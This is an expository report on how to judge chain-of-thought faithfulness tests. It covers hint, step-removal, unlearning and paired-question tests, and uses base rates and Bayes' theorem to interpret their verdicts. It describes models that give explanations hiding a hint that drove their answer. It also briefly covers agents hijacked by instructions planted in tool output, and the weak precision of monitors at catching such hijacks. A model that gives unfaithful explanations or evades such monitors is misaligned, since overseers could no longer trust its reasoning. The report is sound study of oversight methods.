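# Base rates of unfaithful explanations and the predictive value of faithfulness tests

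## What faithfulness tests check and how they can err

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before or with its answer. It often helps the model solve multi-step problems, and people also read it as an explanation. An auditor may rely on it when deciding whether to trust an answer about a patient or a legal case. But the way a model generates text doesn't guarantee that the written steps produced the answer. An explanation is unfaithful if it misstates or omits what produced the answer. A faithfulness test is any procedure that labels or scores explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

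Faithfulness tests fail some faithful explanations and pass some unfaithful ones. How far an auditor can rely on a result depends on how often the test errs and on the base rate, which is the share of explanations in the tested population that are truly unfaithful.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Discussions of faithfulness usually start from a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged their field to make in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, while a plausible one convinces human readers. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the program's real reasoning. If it is plausible but unfaithful, the judge has seemingly good grounds for a prediction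 that the program reached some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this might be the worst case.

Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Oana-Maria Camburu's definition, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), distinguishes a faithful explanation from a sound argument for the right answer. A model can write a valid proof that played no part in its answer, or accurately report the mistake that led it to a wrong one. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two expert annotators labelled explanations from four models on questions of logic, fact, mathematics and biology. They judged the explanation unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers and faithful for 189 of 393 wrong ones. The counts differ in a later release of the data, but all four combinations of correctness and faithfulness remain common. The labels rest on human judgement, which Jacovi and Goldberg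 had argued can measure only plausibility, since a reader who already understood the model would need no explanation. The counts therefore record what experts find suspect, which is indirect evidence about what happened inside the models.

### How four kinds of test reach a verdict

A hint test plants a cue in the prompt and, if the model's answer follows the cue, checks whether its explanation mentions the cue. The design goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, who put biasing examples into prompts and found that models followed the bias in their answers but left it out of their explanations. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the current form of the procedure. The tester asks a multiple-choice question plainly, records the answer, and then asks again with an extra line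 at the front, for instance that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, where B is chosen at random from the options the model did not pick. If the model does not switch to B, the test yields no verdict. If it does switch, the explanation passes when it mentions the suggestion and fails when it doesn't. A keyword search can misjudge what counts as a mention, because a chain of thought may bring up the hint only in a closing check, so Zaman and Srivastava used a second language model as the judge, which agreed with their own annotations 80 percent of the time.

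Other tests keep the question the same and alter the model's written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes, reworded them, or replaced them with rows of dots, then asked for the final answer. In one problem, 30 percent of a fictional people own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent and chose the listed option of 4.67 percent. This change suggests that the model was using its written reasoning. If it had still chosen 7.2 percent, the reasoning would have looked post hoc, meaning written after the answer was already settled.

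Those experiments used a model of that period and produced rates for whole tasks. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems and less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues warned that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that they had no independent way to check the model's real reasoning. Later researchers adapted the idea to score a single explanation. They deleted each step in turn, measured how much the probability of the original answer changed, and averaged the changes over the steps. A low average counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

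A test can also do without hints and edits and look for contradictions between paired questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X, after filtering out pairs where the same answer to both could make sense. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No when they asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and it argued from hemispheres. To the reverse question it also answered No in 126 of 200 samples; in the explanation that the researchers print, it now argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. One slip is not enough for a verdict of unfaithful. Three conditions must hold:

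- The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions lean towards Yes or No by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it gets wrong more often is the one whose correct answer runs against that lean.

The test covers a pair of explanations, so a failure doesn't show which one is unfaithful. A failure can also be a false alarm. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that a change of wording might lead a model to recall different facts, in which case each explanation could accurately describe different reasoning. They found signs of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began, which is evidence against that possibility, but they don't claim to have settled the question. Passing doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a model that relies on the same unstated shortcut both times will pass.

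The simplest method to apply is to ask a language model to judge the explanation. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the question, the answer options and the full chain of thought, but not the correct answer, and asked for an unfaithfulness score from 0 to 100. A cut-off turns the score into a verdict. This method needs no second run of the model under test and works on any explanation. But the judge sees only the text, so the objection that Jacovi and Goldberg raised against human readers seems to apply to it too. Judges matched the human labels best overall among the eleven methods that Shen and colleagues compared. One would expect this result whether judges detect unfaithfulness or merely share human readers' sense of what looks suspicious.

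### The table of verdict against truth

Whatever the method, a verdict is either a flag ("unfaithful") or a pass ("faithful"). This report treats a flag as the positive result, just as a positive medical test means that the test found the disease. Shen and colleagues do the same, coding unfaithful as 1 and faithful as 0, but many papers score the other way round. For example, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that a keyword detector rated 74.4 percent of 10,276 explanations from hint tests as faithful, which is a flag rate of 25.6 percent.

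Suppose that an auditor tests 1,000 explanations, of which 200 are truly unfaithful. The counts below are an illustration and come from no study.

| | Truly unfaithful | Truly faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 140 (correct flags) | 120 (false flags) | 260 |
| Pass | 60 (false passes) | 680 (correct passes) | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Five quantities follow from it.

| Quantity | Definition | In the illustration |
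|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all explanations that are truly unfaithful | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Sensitivity | Share of unfaithful explanations that the test flags | 140 / 200 = 70% |
| Specificity | Share of faithful explanations that the test passes | 680 / 800 = 85% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged explanations that are truly unfaithful | 140 / 260 = 54% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of passed explanations that are truly faithful | 680 / 740 = 92% |

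Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one column of the first table, from explanations already known to be unfaithful or faithful. The predictive values are calculated along the rows, which mix the two kinds, so they change with the base rate even if the test stays the same. Here the test catches 70 percent of unfaithful explanations and clears 85 percent of faithful ones, but only slightly more than half of its flags are correct. The 800 faithful explanations produce 120 flags, nearly as many as the 140 from the 200 unfaithful ones. The high NPV partly reflects the base rate, since an auditor who passed every explanation without testing would be right 80 percent of the time.

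A paper that treats "faithful" as the positive result swaps these names. Its sensitivity (often called "recall") is called specificity here, and its PPV (often called "precision") is called NPV here.

### A false flag and a false pass

A step-removal test can raise a false flag, marking a faithful explanation as unfaithful. Suppose a model computes 5! by writing 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 and actually reaches its answer this way. A tester deletes the multiplication and asks again, and the model redoes it and answers 120. The test flags the explanation because the deletion didn't change the answer.

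Angdembay and colleagues think this happens often. They reanalysed the FaithCoT-Bench data, where a higher step-removal score is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation. Among correct answers, explanations that annotators had labelled faithful averaged 0.230 and those labelled post hoc averaged 0.405, the opposite of the expected order. They suggest that a model that has actually solved a problem can recover from a missing step, whereas a rationalisation built tightly around a given answer breaks down without it. The human labels have the weakness already described, but the proposed mechanism doesn't depend on them.

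A hint experiment shows how these tests can pass an unfaithful explanation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered E to an algebra problem. When the prompt included a user's remark that the answer might be B, which was correct, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the remark. The explanation is plausible and reaches the correct answer, so a judge that reads only this text has no reason to reject it. Step removal does no better on explanations of this type. In comparisons between hint-driven and genuine explanations from the same model, it scored the genuine one as more faithful only 39 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The genuine explanations came from problems the model could already solve, which makes them especially prone to the re-derivation problem, so the comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than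 for how common such errors are.

Even in this example, the hint's effect on the answers is inferred. Llama solved 59 percent of the problems in this hinted set when the researchers asked again without the hint, so some of the switches may be due more to chance than to the hint. The experiment shows only that the answer changed when the hint was present and that the explanation left the hint out. According to Zaman and Srivastava, hint tests can also wrongly flag explanations as unfaithful, because leaving out the hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful.

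### Three readings of an unchanged answer

If a model can rebuild a deleted step from what it knows, an obvious remedy is to remove the knowledge too. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, did this by further training. They split a chain of thought into sentences, adjusted the model's internal parameters to make one sentence much less likely, and asked the question again with no chain of thought at all. They repeated this for each sentence, starting from the original model every time. If unlearning any one sentence changed the answer, they counted the explanation as faithful. To make sure that they had not simply damaged the model, they checked that its answers to other questions mostly stayed the same. (They call this check "specificity", which has nothing to do with the specificity of a test.)

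Tutek and colleagues see three possible reasons for an unchanged answer. The procedure may have failed to find and erase the reasoning the model really used. The model may have had several valid routes to the answer, so losing one made no difference. Or the explanation may have been unfaithful. The test flags the explanation in all three cases, but an auditor is looking only for the third.

For Llama-3-8B on a set of difficult science questions, unlearning a reasoning step changed the answer in 39.6 percent of cases, so the test would flag the other 60.4 percent as unfaithful. Inserting mistakes into the written reasoning on the same questions changed the answer in only 16.2 percent of cases and would flag 83.8 percent. Tutek and colleagues treat the share of changed answers as a lower bound on faithfulness. The share of flags is then an upper bound on unfaithfulness, provided that the changes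 come from erasing the step and not from unintended damage to the model. They claim that their method has high precision in identifying faithful explanations, but they don't claim high recall. With the flag as the positive result, this means that NPV is high but specificity may be low. A pass would then be strong evidence that an explanation is faithful, while a flag would be weak evidence that it is unfaithful. However, they measured neither NPV nor specificity, because they had no independent record of which explanations were faithful.

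An auditor likewise has one explanation and one test verdict, and doesn't know whether the explanation is faithful. Studies that report how often a model's explanations fail a test describe a population, but, as Shen and colleagues point out, the person who has to act on an answer needs to know about the explanation in front of her. She needs to know how likely that explanation is to be unfaithful, given the verdict.

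## The view that a verdict cannot be read without the base rate

On one view, the auditor cannot get that probability from the verdict alone. Unless the test never errs, she also has to know or assume how common unfaithful explanations are in the population hers came from. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, made this argument about clinical psychology, where practitioners used test scores to help decide how to classify and treat patients. A later psychology paper, *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, says Meehl and Rosen had noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse the chance that a patient with some condition shows a sign with the chance that a patient who shows the sign has the condition.

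An auditor would make the same mistake if she learned that a test catches 80 percent of unfaithful explanations and concluded that a flagged explanation is 80 percent likely to be unfaithful.

### From counts to formulas

A hypothetical test has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. If the auditor runs it on 1,000 explanations, of which 200 are unfaithful, it flags 160 of the unfaithful explanations and 80 of the 800 faithful ones. So 160 of the 240 flags are correct, a PPV of 67 percent. The test passes the other 760 explanations, of which 720 are faithful, so the NPV is 95 percent.

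Dividing every count by 1,000 turns it into a probability, and the same calculation becomes Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability. With the vertical bar standing for "given":

P(unfaithful | flag) = P(flag | unfaithful) × P(unfaithful) / P(flag)

The left side is the PPV. On the right, P(flag | unfaithful) is the sensitivity and P(unfaithful) is the base rate. P(flag) is the probability that an explanation is unfaithful and the test flags it, plus the probability that it is faithful and the test flags it. Substituting this sum gives the formula that Altman and Bland (1994) set out for doctors in *Diagnostic tests 2*, in the *British Medical Journal*. The same steps for a pass give the NPV.

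PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

NPV = (specificity × (1 − base rate)) / (specificity × (1 − base rate) + (1 − sensitivity) × base rate)

If specificity is 1, the false-positive term in the denominator of the PPV formula is zero, so every flag is correct whatever the base rate. At any lower specificity, the PPV depends on the base rate.

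Altman and Bland's example is a liver scan with a sensitivity of 0.895 and a specificity of 0.628. In the study that supplied the data, 75 percent of the patients had an abnormal liver. The scan was right for 231 of the 263 patients with an abnormal result (88 percent) and for 54 of the 81 with a normal one (67 percent). In a clinic where only 25 percent of patients had an abnormal liver, the same scan would have a PPV of 45 percent and an NPV of 95 percent. A doctor there who relied on the published 88 percent would expect about one in eight abnormal results to be a false alarm, but more than half would be. Altman and Bland concluded that predictive values from one study don't apply everywhere.

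### The odds form

The same theorem is easier to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a base rate of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. If we write Bayes' theorem once for "unfaithful" and once for "faithful" and divide the first by the second, P(flag) cancels, which leaves:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

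The likelihood ratio is how often a verdict occurs among unfaithful explanations divided by how often it occurs among faithful ones. For a flag it is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and for a pass it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. In the illustration, these are 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 and 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22. A flag multiplies the odds that the explanation is unfaithful by 8, from 1:4 to 2:1, which is the same 67 percent probability found from the counts. A pass multiplies them by 0.22, to about 1:18, or a 5 percent probability.

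By medical convention, a likelihood ratio above 10 is strong evidence for a condition, and a ratio below 0.1 is strong evidence against it. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of charts that detect shifts in a series of measurements, uses this convention. The illustrative test meets neither threshold. But even strong evidence can leave a conclusion improbable. If the base rate is 1 percent, a flag with a ratio of 10 raises the probability to only 9 percent. Altman and Bland warned that a high likelihood ratio doesn't make a positive result a good sign that the disease is present.

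A test that flags faithful and unfaithful explanations equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a flag doesn't change the odds that an explanation is unfaithful. If the ratio is below 1, a flag is evidence that the explanation is faithful, whatever the base rate. Step removal may have a ratio below 1 for explanations that a hint produced, because it tended to score them as more faithful than genuine ones, but this depends on where the tester sets the cut-off.

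### One test at five base rates

The next table shows the illustrative test's results for 100,000 explanations at five base rates. The test's sensitivity stays at 80 percent and its specificity at 90 percent.

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | PPV | False passes | Correct passes | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 5,000 | 89% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 82% |
| 20% | 16,000 | 8,000 | 67% | 4,000 | 72,000 | 95% |
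| 5% | 4,000 | 9,500 | 30% | 1,000 | 85,500 | 98.8% |
| 1% | 800 | 9,900 | 7.5% | 200 | 89,100 | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% | 20 | 89,910 | 99.98% |

As the base rate falls from 50 percent to 0.1 percent, the number of false flags only doubles, because it can't exceed 10 percent of the explanations. The number of correct flags falls by a factor of 500, which causes most of the drop in the PPV. At a base rate of 1 percent, there are 99 faithful explanations for each unfaithful one. The test is eight times as likely to flag an unfaithful explanation as a faithful one, but faithful explanations are so much more common that false flags outnumber correct flags by about 12 to 1.

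For this test, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when the base rate exceeds one in nine (11 percent). In general, the odds of unfaithfulness before the test must exceed 1 divided by the likelihood ratio of a flag.

When unfaithful explanations are common, the test's passes become unreliable. False passes outnumber false flags once the base rate is above a third. At a base rate of 80 percent, the test would produce 16,000 false passes and 2,000 false flags. Its flags would be right 97 percent of the time, but only 53 percent of the explanations it passed would be faithful. An auditor clearing explanations for use in a hospital would learn little from a pass at that base rate, although the same pass leaves hardly any doubt where unfaithfulness is rare.

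The base rate also determines which improvement to the test is worth making. At a base rate of 1 percent, raising sensitivity from 80 to 100 percent would raise the PPV only from 7.5 to 9.2 percent, while halving the false positive rate from 10 to 5 percent would raise it to 14 percent. To reach a PPV of 90 percent with sensitivity still at 80 percent, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 faithful explanations.

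People who use tests professionally often give the base rate too little weight. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry*, a paper on a method of staining tissue, describes a question that David Eddy put to an informal group of about 100 physicians. He asked how likely a woman with a 1 percent risk of breast cancer is to have the disease if her mammogram points to cancer. The mammogram had a sensitivity of 79.2 percent and a specificity of 90.4 percent, almost the same as the test in the table. The correct answer is 7.7 percent, and Eddy reported that the physicians gave too little weight to the 1 percent base rate. More recently, *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports the same neglect, in varying degrees, in many surgeons' answers to clinical scenarios.

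### What a high NPV is worth

At a base rate of 1 percent, the NPV in the last column of the table is high mainly because few explanations are unfaithful. Of the explanations that the test passes, 99.8 percent are faithful. But 99 percent of all the explanations are faithful, so a test that flagged a random tenth of them would have an NPV of 99 percent. The actual test improves on that by 0.8 of a percentage point.

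The pass is still useful because it lowers the chance of unfaithfulness from 1 percent to 0.22 percent, a large reduction if each unfaithful explanation does serious harm. Altman and Bland suggest comparing the probability before and after a test as one way to judge how useful the test is. Readers can't make this comparison if a developer reports an NPV of 99.8 percent without the base rate.

Meehl and Rosen proposed a stricter standard, that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would, because clinicians can often make accurate statements from past experience of how common a condition is. They complained that readers couldn't apply this standard to most published tests, because base rates were "virtually never reported".

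The illustrative test meets the standard only at base rates between about 11 and 82 percent. At a base rate of 20 percent, it gives the right verdict on 88 percent of explanations, while an auditor who called every explanation faithful would be right on 80 percent. At 5 percent, the test is right on 89.5 percent and that auditor on 95 percent. Above 82 percent, calling every explanation unfaithful would be more accurate than using the test.

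Counting correct decisions treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which may not suit an auditor. Suppose missing an unfaithful explanation is ten times as bad as raising a false flag. Acting on a flag is then worthwhile whenever the PPV exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The test would be worth using at a base rate of 5 percent, where its PPV is 30 percent, but still not at 1 percent, where its PPV is 7.5 percent. Weighting the errors differently changes the PPV an auditor should require, but the auditor still needs to know the test's PPV.

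### Detectors for hijacked agents, invented citations and unethical plans

Researchers have recently applied this argument to other detectors in AI. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors meant to catch attacks on agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a mail client or a payment service. An attacker can plant instructions in the text that a tool returns, and these may hijack the agent to serve the attacker's purposes. A detector reads the record of the agent's tool calls and raises an alert if the agent looks hijacked.

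Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of such detectors. In test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal cases, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the cases. None of the evaluations varied that share. The researchers expect successful attacks to be a small and unknown share of the sessions that a security team audits.

They then trained their own detectors and calculated precision (PPV) at attack rates of 1 to 10 percent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, so it would score a random hijacked session as more suspicious than a random clean one 88 percent of the time. They set its alarm threshold to catch 80 percent of the attacks in the training data. At an attack rate of 2 percent, only 7.6 percent of its alerts were correct, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. Since there are 49 clean sessions for each hijacked one at that rate, these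 figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 4. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and hijacked sessions, about 80 percent of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor from other researchers, did little better on this measure. It asks a language model whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with an open model on a second benchmark and measured an AUROC of 0.930. With its default decision rule, however, its precision was 9.6 percent at a 2 percent attack rate.

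The citation checkers tested in *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) show a similar pattern. Language models sometimes invent references, and scientific conferences have begun to screen papers for them. Kim and colleagues tested checkers on real and faulty bibliography entries and reported each checker's detection rate (its sensitivity) and false positive rate. In the data behind their main results, 54 percent of the entries were faulty. The table gives some of their results. The two PPV columns are calculated from those results, and the 2 percent base rate is assumed.

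| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate | PPV at 54% | PPV at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 87% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 71% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 71% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 61% | 2.6% |
| Rule-based checker, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 97% | 35% |

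Database lookups helped GPT-5.1 catch far more faulty entries but also led it to flag more real ones, so its PPV barely changed. Kim and colleagues conclude that the false positive rate limits where anyone can deploy these tools. The checker in the last row has the best figures, but its rule-based part was developed alongside the benchmark, so Kim and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound.

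PPV alone isn't enough to choose a checker, either. Among 10,000 references with 200 faulty ones, Gemini would catch about 95 and raise 490 false flags, while Claude would catch about 183 and raise nearly 1,600. A conference with few staff to review flags might choose Gemini, even though it would miss more than half of the faulty references.

A base rate of 2 percent may even be too high for this use. Kim and colleagues cite an audit by the company GPTZero that found invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, accepted in 2025. That is 1.1 percent of papers, and the share of references that are invented is probably lower, because most papers contain many references. The audit may have missed some cases. Another conference, ICLR, ran an automated checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant false positive rate.

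The composition of a test set can raise the score of a poor detector as well as a good one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 sequences of actions in matched pairs, one ethical and one that ends in an unethical act. A monitor sees only the steps before any open wrongdoing and predicts how the sequence will end. The benchmark's score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas when it answered without extended reasoning. A monitor that flagged everything in this half-unethical set would get the same score, since its sensitivity would be 1 and its precision 0.5, so the model was probably flagging every sequence or nearly every one. It still scored far above three specialised safety models, whose averages ranged from 0.175 to 0.261. If only 8 percent of the sequences were unethical, flagging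 everything would give a precision of 8 percent and an F1 of 0.15.

### What carries over to explanations

The formulas also apply to faithfulness tests, because they follow from the definitions of the terms and hold for any test with two verdicts. But the sensitivity and specificity must be right for the population being tested. Abbasi and colleagues explicitly assume that the score distributions of attacked and clean sessions each stay the same when attacks become rarer. This assumption can fail. In their own experiment, changing only the share of clean sessions that were hard to tell from attacks moved the precision at a 2 percent attack rate between 3.9 and 11.7 percent. Faithfulness tests may have the same weakness, because a model can rebuild a deleted step more readily on an easy problem than on a hard one.

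Hijacked sessions and invented references are probably rare, but there is no general reason to assume the same of unfaithful explanations, and their measured rates vary widely. In FaithCoT-Bench, by Shen and colleagues, annotators judged 389 of 1,183 explanations (33 percent) unfaithful. At that base rate, the illustrative test would have a PPV of 80 percent and an NPV of 90 percent, so both verdicts would be useful to an auditor. The base rate was 23 percent among correct answers and 52 percent among wrong ones. If the test's error rates were the same in both groups, a flag would be right 71 percent of the time for a correct answer and 90 percent of the time for a wrong one. An auditor who knows whether the answer is correct should use that knowledge when reading the flag.

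The base rate must cover only the explanations that the test can judge. For a hint test, it is the share of unfaithful explanations among those that accompany a switch to the hinted answer, which may be very different from the share among all the model's explanations.

Error rates are harder to establish for faithfulness tests than for reference checkers. Kim and colleagues could build faulty references by altering real ones, so they knew which were which. Even so, the ranking of the checkers depended on whether a real paper with, say, the wrong conference attached counts as a hallucination. Nobody can construct a faithful explanation with the same confidence, or look one up in a database. If human annotators supply the labels, a PPV calculated from them is the chance that the annotators would agree with the flag. How close this is to the chance that the explanation is unfaithful depends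 on the annotators' accuracy, which the PPV formula does not include.

When unfaithfulness is rare, even a perfectly labeled dataset may have too few faithful explanations to estimate a test's PPV precisely. The annotators of FaithCoT-Bench judged 794 explanations faithful. Suppose a new test flagged none of them. Its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.38 percent, the 95 percent upper confidence limit. With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a base rate of 1 percent, the PPV could then be anywhere from 68 to 100 percent. Ruling out a PPV below 90 percent would require more than 3,000 faithful explanations with no false flags.

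An auditor who leaves out the base rate still makes an assumption about it. If she treats a flag from the illustrative test as more likely right than wrong, she is assuming that more than one in nine of the explanations in her population are unfaithful. One might object that she seldom knows the base rate and that a guess would only give her conclusion false precision, but it is better to state the assumption so that others can dispute it.

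## The view that tests should be judged by measures free of the base rate

Researchers who publish a faithfulness test can't tell an auditor what base rate to assume, because they don't know which model wrote the explanations she will check, or whether the questions were about algebra or medicine. On a second view, they should therefore report only measures that describe the test itself, such as sensitivity and specificity, and let each user supply her own base rate. They shouldn't rank tests by precision (PPV) or F1, because both depend on the proportion of unfaithful explanations in the benchmark.

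The makers of a benchmark choose its mix of positive and negative cases, often for good reasons unrelated to how common those cases are elsewhere. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks for comparing methods that analyse chains of thought. In one, a method reads part of a chain of thought and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens (word fragments). Long chains are more often near their end, so a method could partly succeed by measuring length. To prevent this, the researchers balanced positive and negative cases within each band of length, which made half of all cases positive. Any precision measured on this set partly reflects that balancing.

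F1 has the same problem, as a formula in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) makes clear:

F1 = 2 / (2 + [(1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) / base rate + 1 − sensitivity] / sensitivity)

The ratio (1 − base rate) / base rate is 1 in a balanced set and 49 at a base rate of 2 percent. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) calculated F1 for a test with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, the same as in the earlier illustration. F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016 as the base rate fell from 50 to 0.1 percent.

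A laboratory can measure a test's sensitivity and specificity once, on any mix with enough faithful and unfaithful explanations, and share the results. A hospital and a software company can then each put those results and their own base rate into the PPV formula.

### AUROC, balanced accuracy and g-mean squared

Many tests produce a score, and a user has to choose a cut-off to turn it into a verdict. AUROC compares the scores without a cut-off. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one unfaithful and one faithful explanation, in which the unfaithful one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a test gives three unfaithful explanations suspicion scores of 90, 70 and 40, and four faithful ones scores of 80, 50, 30 and 20. These form twelve pairs. The score of 90 is higher than all four faithful scores, 70 is higher than three and 40 is higher than two, so the AUROC is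 9/12 = 0.75.

Copying each faithful explanation ten times would give 90 pairs out of 120, so AUROC would stay the same. Baygin and colleagues did this on a larger scale, starting with 100 positive and 100 negative cases and repeating every negative case 99 times. AUROC was 0.866 in both sets, while average precision, a summary of precision over all cut-offs, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects the common criticism that AUROC is "optimistic" when positive cases are rare. It argues that the probability AUROC expresses has the same meaning whatever the proportion of positive cases.

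Two other measures are calculated from a test's verdicts. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A rule that never flags anything has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, however rare unfaithful explanations are. G-mean squared is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) used it as the main measure of how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. Ivanova and colleagues prefer g-mean squared to F1 because F1 ignores correct passes and favours the positive class.

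G-mean squared, the product of sensitivity and specificity, penalizes a one-sided test more than balanced accuracy, their average, does. On the task about when a model stops reasoning, one monitor built on GPT-5.2 predicted "yes" for every case. Its sensitivity was 1 and its specificity 0, so its g-mean squared was 0, while its balanced accuracy was 0.5. A monitor that flags cases at random has an expected g-mean squared of at most 0.25, which it reaches by flagging half of them.

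Researchers who plant hints use a more complicated version. A positive result there means that the monitor found the hint's influence in the chain of thought, so the score depends on both the model's explanations and the monitor. Researchers adjust the sensitivity because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer without needing the hint. Suppose a model gives that answer 20 percent of the time without the hint and 50 percent of the time with it. The hint then caused at least (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 60 percent of the hinted answers given when it was present. If the monitor reports an influence in 45 percent of all those hinted answers, the adjusted sensitivity is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Researchers multiply this by the geometric mean of two specificities, one measured with the hint and one without.

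The adjustment attributes every detection to answers that the hint caused. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, proved that it therefore gives an upper bound on the monitor's true sensitivity to such answers, and derived a lower bound by attributing as many detections as possible to the other answers. In the illustration, the lower bound is (0.45 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.60, or 8 percent. The choice of bound can change a conclusion. After Fu and colleagues trained a small model to describe what influenced it, its score on one task rose by 12.45 points with the upper bound and fell by 6.22 with the lower. This version of g-mean squared isn't free of the base rate either, since it depends on an estimate of how many hinted answers the hint caused.

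### Causal Diagnosticity

To calculate any of these measures for a faithfulness test, a researcher needs explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, addressed this problem for explanations that score each input word by its importance. They paired scores from an established method with random scores, which were very likely to be less faithful. They defined a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it rates the more faithful explanation in a pair higher.

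Random words can't serve as a written explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, change the facts the model relies on. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make one copy of a model treat her as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer No, but for different reasons. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A faithfulness metric scores this explanation and the lawyer explanation against the first copy, and succeeds if it gives the researcher explanation the strictly higher score. Causal Diagnosticity is the share of pairs of explanations for which the metric succeeds.

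In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made each edit by stating the new fact in the prompt and constructed the explanations to match the edits. The table gives their results for metrics applied to chains of thought, with Qwen-2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second. The first four metrics alter the reasoning in the ways Lanham and colleagues introduced and measure the change in the answer's probability. CC-SHAP compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation.

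| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
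| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

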